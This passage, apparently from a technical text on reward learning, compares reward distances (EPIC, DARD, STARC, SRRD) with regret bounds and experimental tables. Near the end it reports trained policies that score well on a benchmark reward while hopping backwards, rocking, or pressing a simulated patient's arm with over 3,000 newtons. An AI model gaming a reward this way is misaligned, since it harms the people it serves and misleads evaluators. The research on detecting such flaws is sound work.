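$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at that step. If the coverage distribution gives no weight to a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough, so the guarantee does not hold.

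The guarantee holds even for environments with different dynamics, as long as the coverage condition holds. But the bound is loose. In the two-state example, a policy that always moves to state 1 repeats a single transition. The coverage distribution gives that transition a weight of 1/4, so K is 4. With the root mean square of the rewards as the norm, the right side of the bound is about 453 times the distance. No policy in this example can lose more than 10 points, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.022. It is more useful as a proof that regret goes to zero as the distance does than as a way to calculate regret.

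The reverse doesn't hold, because a large distance may cause no regret. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so even optimizing the negated reward causes no regret.

### Good imitation with a bad reward

The strongest evidence that successful imitation can hide a bad reward comes from PointMaze, a simulation in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for it by several methods. Two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. Training pushes the policy to behave so much like the demonstrator that a classifier can't tell them apart, and the classifier supplies the reward. An expert policy provided 100,000 steps of demonstrations.

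For each learned reward, the researchers then discarded any policy that came with it and trained new ones from scratch, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better. The EPIC distances use transitions from a policy that acts at random.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return of the policy trained alongside | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
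|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, from states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, from states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policy trained alongside the states-only reward returned −5.43, almost as good as policies trained on the true reward, so an evaluator who ran it would have had no reason to suspect the reward. But new policies trained on the same reward in the same maze returned −27.3. When the learned reward also used actions, the policy trained alongside it did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, but the reward's EPIC distance was 0.78, worse than the 0.71 of an unrelated reward.

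Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the original policy makes and wrong on those that an untrained policy makes. The original policy also learned from a reward that kept changing during training, so its success doesn't show that the final reward could have trained it. The comparison slightly favors the original policies, because the researchers kept the best of five adversarial runs but averaged the fresh policies over nine. That can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points, though.

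Policies trained on the reward learned from preferences behaved almost like experts in both mazes. This doesn't make preferences the better method in general, because the researchers used the true reward to generate unlimited, error-free comparisons across a wide range of transitions. In the second maze, a policy trained on the learned reward even did better than one trained on the true reward. A policy's return depends on how easy the reward is to optimise as well as on whether it is right, so it helps to measure the reward separately.

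### A mirage that narrow coverage misses

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, called "Mirage", to fool their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. New policies trained on Mirage got a return of −30.4.

| Transitions used for the comparison | EPIC distance of Mirage |
|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
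| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert goes straight to the goal and almost never comes near the mirage. With only the expert's transitions, the estimated distance is the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. The random policy rarely gets past the wall. The mixture switches between the two policies as it goes, so it often gets past the wall using the expert policy, then moves at random and reaches the mirage often enough to reveal the difference.

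This failure matters for value learners because the natural coverage distribution is the demonstrator's own record, which is the narrowest of the three. A clinician's record contains few of the treatments that a badly mistaken reward would favour. Adding random behaviour worked in a small maze, but errors in situations that neither policy reaches would still go unnoticed.

A good reward can also look bad when the transitions cover too little of the environment. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the reward learned by regression had a distance of 0.705, almost exactly that of an unrelated reward. The true reward probably varies so little within the square that small errors in the learned reward outweigh that variation. Apart from Mirage, the rewards ranked in the same order on the random, expert and mixed transitions, but that order changed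 inside the square.

### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC draws its random states independently, so its averages include impossible moves, such as a household robot jumping across a room in a single step. A programmed reward has a definite value for such a move, but a learned reward's value is arbitrary because its training included nothing like it.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It requires a model of the environment's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The canonical form becomes

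$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now S′ is a state the model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one it predicts after a random action in s′. The averages for leaving s and s′ therefore contain only realistic moves. The last average can still include an impossible jump from S′ to S″, but both states are close to the original transition. The correlation and the distance formula are the same as in EPIC.

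Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. One of their rewards was a shaped copy of the true reward on possible transitions and pure noise on impossible ones. Higher returns are better here. The distances again use transitions from a random policy.

| Simulation | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of a policy trained on it |
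|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| | Noise on impossible moves | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| | Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Noise on impossible moves | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| | Preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rates the regression reward as almost unrelated to the true one, although policies trained on it do very well. When the researchers trained the same kind of reward on impossible moves too, its EPIC distance fell from 0.69 to 0.01, so those moves caused the problem. In Reacher, the preference reward has a slightly smaller EPIC distance than the regression reward, although policies trained on it get less than half the return. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances of 0.05 and 0.06 are too close to suggest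 such a large difference in returns.

EPIC's high distances have some justification. EPIC compares rewards without assuming anything about the dynamics, and a reward that is noise on impossible moves would fail if those moves became possible. DARD suits an evaluator who expects the environment to stay the same. But Wulfe and colleagues found in PointMaze that DARD mostly compares the noise in the two rewards when every move available from a state earns nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps.

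### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

*STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), defines a family of distances, each computed in three steps.

The canonical form in the first step removes shaping and also evens out how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. One version is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

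where S′ is a state that can follow action a in state s, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. The second step divides the result by its own size, so that scale no longer matters. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example as a straight line.

In the previous section, two reward functions gave removing the ventilator the same average reward on one ward but not on a second, where removal succeeded less often. If the functions are otherwise the same, they rank all policies in the same order on the first ward, so their STARC distance is 0 there, but it is positive on the second ward. An evaluator therefore has to calculate STARC for the environment where the policy will be used. Samples of what happens after each action are enough for this, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact dynamics.

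For any two policies, if the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

J₁ is the expected return under the true reward R₁, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to a policy with a higher return under the learned reward. EPIC's original bound covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. The STARC bound also covers policies from training that stops before reaching an optimum, as it usually does.

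The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks in this way, the loss is at least a constant L times the same range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its upper bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose every policy in an environment earns between 100 and 101 points. Losing 1 point is the largest possible loss, but it is small compared with the size of the rewards. EPIC also lacks a lower bound, because two rewards that rank all policies identically, such as those on the first ward, can still have a positive EPIC distance.

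Part of this disagreement is about what the distance is for. Gleave and colleagues wanted one that holds for any dynamics, but their example of an environment that ignores the agent shows that no such distance can have a lower bound on regret. STARC obtains its lower bound by fixing the environment. DARD also fixes the environment, but Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a regret bound for it and that impossible transitions can still affect it through the last average.

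They compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, and calculated how strongly each distance correlates with regret.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, straight-line measure | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |

The study measured regret in the same environment that STARC uses to calculate the distance, which favours STARC over EPIC. DARD has the same advantage but hardly benefits. The correlation also depends on how the distance measures size. It dropped to 0.052 with EPIC's canonical form and a measure based only on the largest difference between the rewards. All the rewards were random functions in small environments, so the study didn't test how a neural network's reward behaves on unfamiliar transitions.

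### Where the zero reward belongs

EPIC's distance is undefined for the zero reward, because correlation with a constant is undefined. STARC divides every other standardised reward by its size, giving it size 1, but leaves the zero reward at the origin because its size is 0. The straight-line distance from the true reward is then 0 for an equivalent reward, 1 for the zero reward, 1.41 for an unrelated reward and 2 for the negated true reward.

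The zero reward therefore appears closer to the truth than a typical random reward. This makes some sense, because a random reward can favor bad policies, while the zero reward favors none. But its worst-case regret is as high as the negated reward's, since all policies score equally under it and a planner could pick the worst. The STARC bounds allow this because they hold only up to constant factors. If the STARC distances of two rewards differ by less than a factor of two, the reward with the smaller distance may not have the lower regret.

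### When the data contain few transitions

EPIC averages over every pair of states, but a record seldom contains more than a small fraction of those pairs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 possible transitions between its 100 squares. An agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 of them.

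This doesn't matter if the evaluator can query the reward function on any transition. But sometimes only a sample of rewards is available. The averages are then wrong, and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped one small reward function in 1,000 random ways and calculated the canonical value of the same transition each time. The value never changed when all the transitions were available. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

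Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over the states that follow one another in the sample. This leaves some shaping behind, so the formula adds four more averages to cancel it. If transitions that follow the dynamics are rarely missing, the shaping that remains, relative to the largest possible canonical reward, is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. In two simulations where the correct distance was 0, SRRD came close to 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC.

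Their second experiment doesn't need a true reward. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of several agents, then tried to identify which agent each reward came from using the rewards nearest to it. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. On intensive-care records the benefit was small. SRRD's accuracy was 59% to 63%, ranging from half a percentage point below EPIC's to nearly three points above it.

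SRRD has to estimate many averages, so it takes more computation than EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues prefer estimating these averages to computing STARC's value functions, which may take about as long as training a policy.

### Close to the reference but no better on the benchmark

The PointMaze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to worse than unrelated, so it isn't surprising that distance predicted which would work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for rewards that are all reasonable.

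In iterative reward design, a language model writes a reward function as computer code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the policy's performance. The model isn't given the benchmark's own reward, so the researchers could use that reward as a reference. They calculated EPIC distances to it for four design methods over five rounds, on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm and four other simulated control tasks, mostly involving movement.

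| | Robot arm tasks | Other control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rewards written by the language model | about 0.2 to 0.3 | about 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The written rewards were far closer to the reference than random ones. But among the written rewards, distance from the reference was almost uncorrelated with benchmark score. The correlations would have been strongly negative if being closer had helped, but on individual tasks they reached both -0.4 and 0.4. Revision didn't bring the rewards closer either. On the robot arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The researchers conclude that the search improves the policy without recovering the reference reward.

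Several features of the study could explain the missing correlation.

- The coverage distribution came only from policies that were already competent. As with Mirage, such transitions can't show what a reward does after a mistake, and a beginner makes many mistakes.
- The comparison used the best reward from each round. Among rewards that have already passed such a selection, small differences in distance may matter less than luck in training.
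- The benchmark score isn't the return under the reference reward. For the robot arm, the score is the share of episodes in which the arm succeeds at least once, while the reference also pays for reaching, grasping and placing along the way. EPIC's bound applies only to the return.
- The bound concerns optimal policies, but each policy in the main comparisons trained for a million steps. A reward that differs from the reference may guide a beginner better, just as Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model can be a better teacher.

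These explanations don't exclude one another, and the study doesn't separate them. Repeating the calculation with transitions from random and half-trained policies would test the coverage explanation without any new training.

### A reward distance needs a chance baseline too

The EPIC scale runs from 0 to 1, but an unrelated reward has a distance of 0.71, so nearly all of the useful range lies below that value. A distance of 0.57 is well over halfway to it. The table adds a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to 0.71.

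| Reward | EPIC distance | Correlation | Skill against 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, preferences | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Closest written rewards | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Furthest written rewards | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| PointMaze, adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| PointMaze, adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

This skill is 0 at chance, like kappa and the correlation in the second step of EPIC. Reporting that correlation next to the distance would prevent most misreadings.

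However, 0.71 is only the theoretical value for uncorrelated rewards. The random rewards in the 2026 study had typical distances of 0.65 on one set of tasks and 0.74 on the other, perhaps because random functions can respond to some of the same features as the reference. A distance of 0.3 has a skill of 0.54 against the 0.65 baseline and 0.59 against the 0.74 baseline. An evaluator should therefore measure random rewards on the same transitions instead of relying on the formula.

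Random rewards are also an easy baseline to beat, as uniform guessing is for an agreement rate. A reward given only for small movements, or only for being near the goal, would be harder to beat. If such a reward is as close to the true reward as the learned one is, learning has added little.

The other end of the scale needs checking too. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances in Reacher from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward, which should have been at 0, came out at 0.90, a random reward at 1.38, and the negated reward, which should have been at 2, at 1.71. Noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance of an unrelated reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the high values to noise that can only add to a distance, but that would not explain why the estimate for the negated reward was too low.

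The estimates are still usable if the evaluator also measures the distances of the random reward (1.38) and the shaped copy (0.90), then rescales so that the random reward scores 0 and the shaped copy scores 1. A reward with a second, less valuable target had an estimated distance of 1.26, so it scores (1.38 − 1.26)/(1.38 − 0.90) = 0.25.

### When nobody has the true reward

All these distances need the true reward as a reference, but outside simulations nobody can write it down, which is the main reason to learn a reward.

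Even a reward that experts wrote for a benchmark may not be the true one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two scripted policies for a simulated humanoid hopped backwards or rocked in place and still scored well on a reward meant for walking or crawling. Nine of 67 learned policies for those tasks earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two raters from the research team judged all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A distance of 0 from such a reference would show only that the learned reward has the same faults.

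Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy reward on a large set of human data and using it as the reference for rewards learned from less data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the learned reward to the true one is at most the learned reward's distance to the proxy plus the proxy's distance to the true reward. If those distances are 0.15 and 0.10, the learned reward is at most 0.25 from the true one. A learned reward 0.50 from the same proxy must be at least 0.40 from the true one. Someone still has to establish the proxy's distance of 0.10 from the true reward, for instance by buying a limited number of expensive judgements. All three distances must use the same coverage distribution.

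Without a proxy, an evaluator can compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues expect larger clusters of rewards to be correct more often, because several methods reached similar answers. This would have worked in PointMaze. By the triangle inequality, the regression and preference rewards are at most 0.11 apart, while the states-only adversarial reward is at least 0.50 from the preference reward. But methods can also agree because they share a wrong assumption. If every method assumes that clinicians are roughly rational and they aren't, the learned rewards may be close to one another but far from the true one.

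The EPIC distance between the inferred and equal weights in the ventilator study would help explain why the two rewards led to almost the same choices. A small distance would mean that the doctors' decisions had barely changed the starting assumptions, while a large one would mean that very different rewards fit the decisions almost equally well. Another check would be to infer the weights separately from two halves of the patients. If the two results are no closer to each other than to a reward with random weights, the record doesn't contain enough information to support a claim about what the doctors value.
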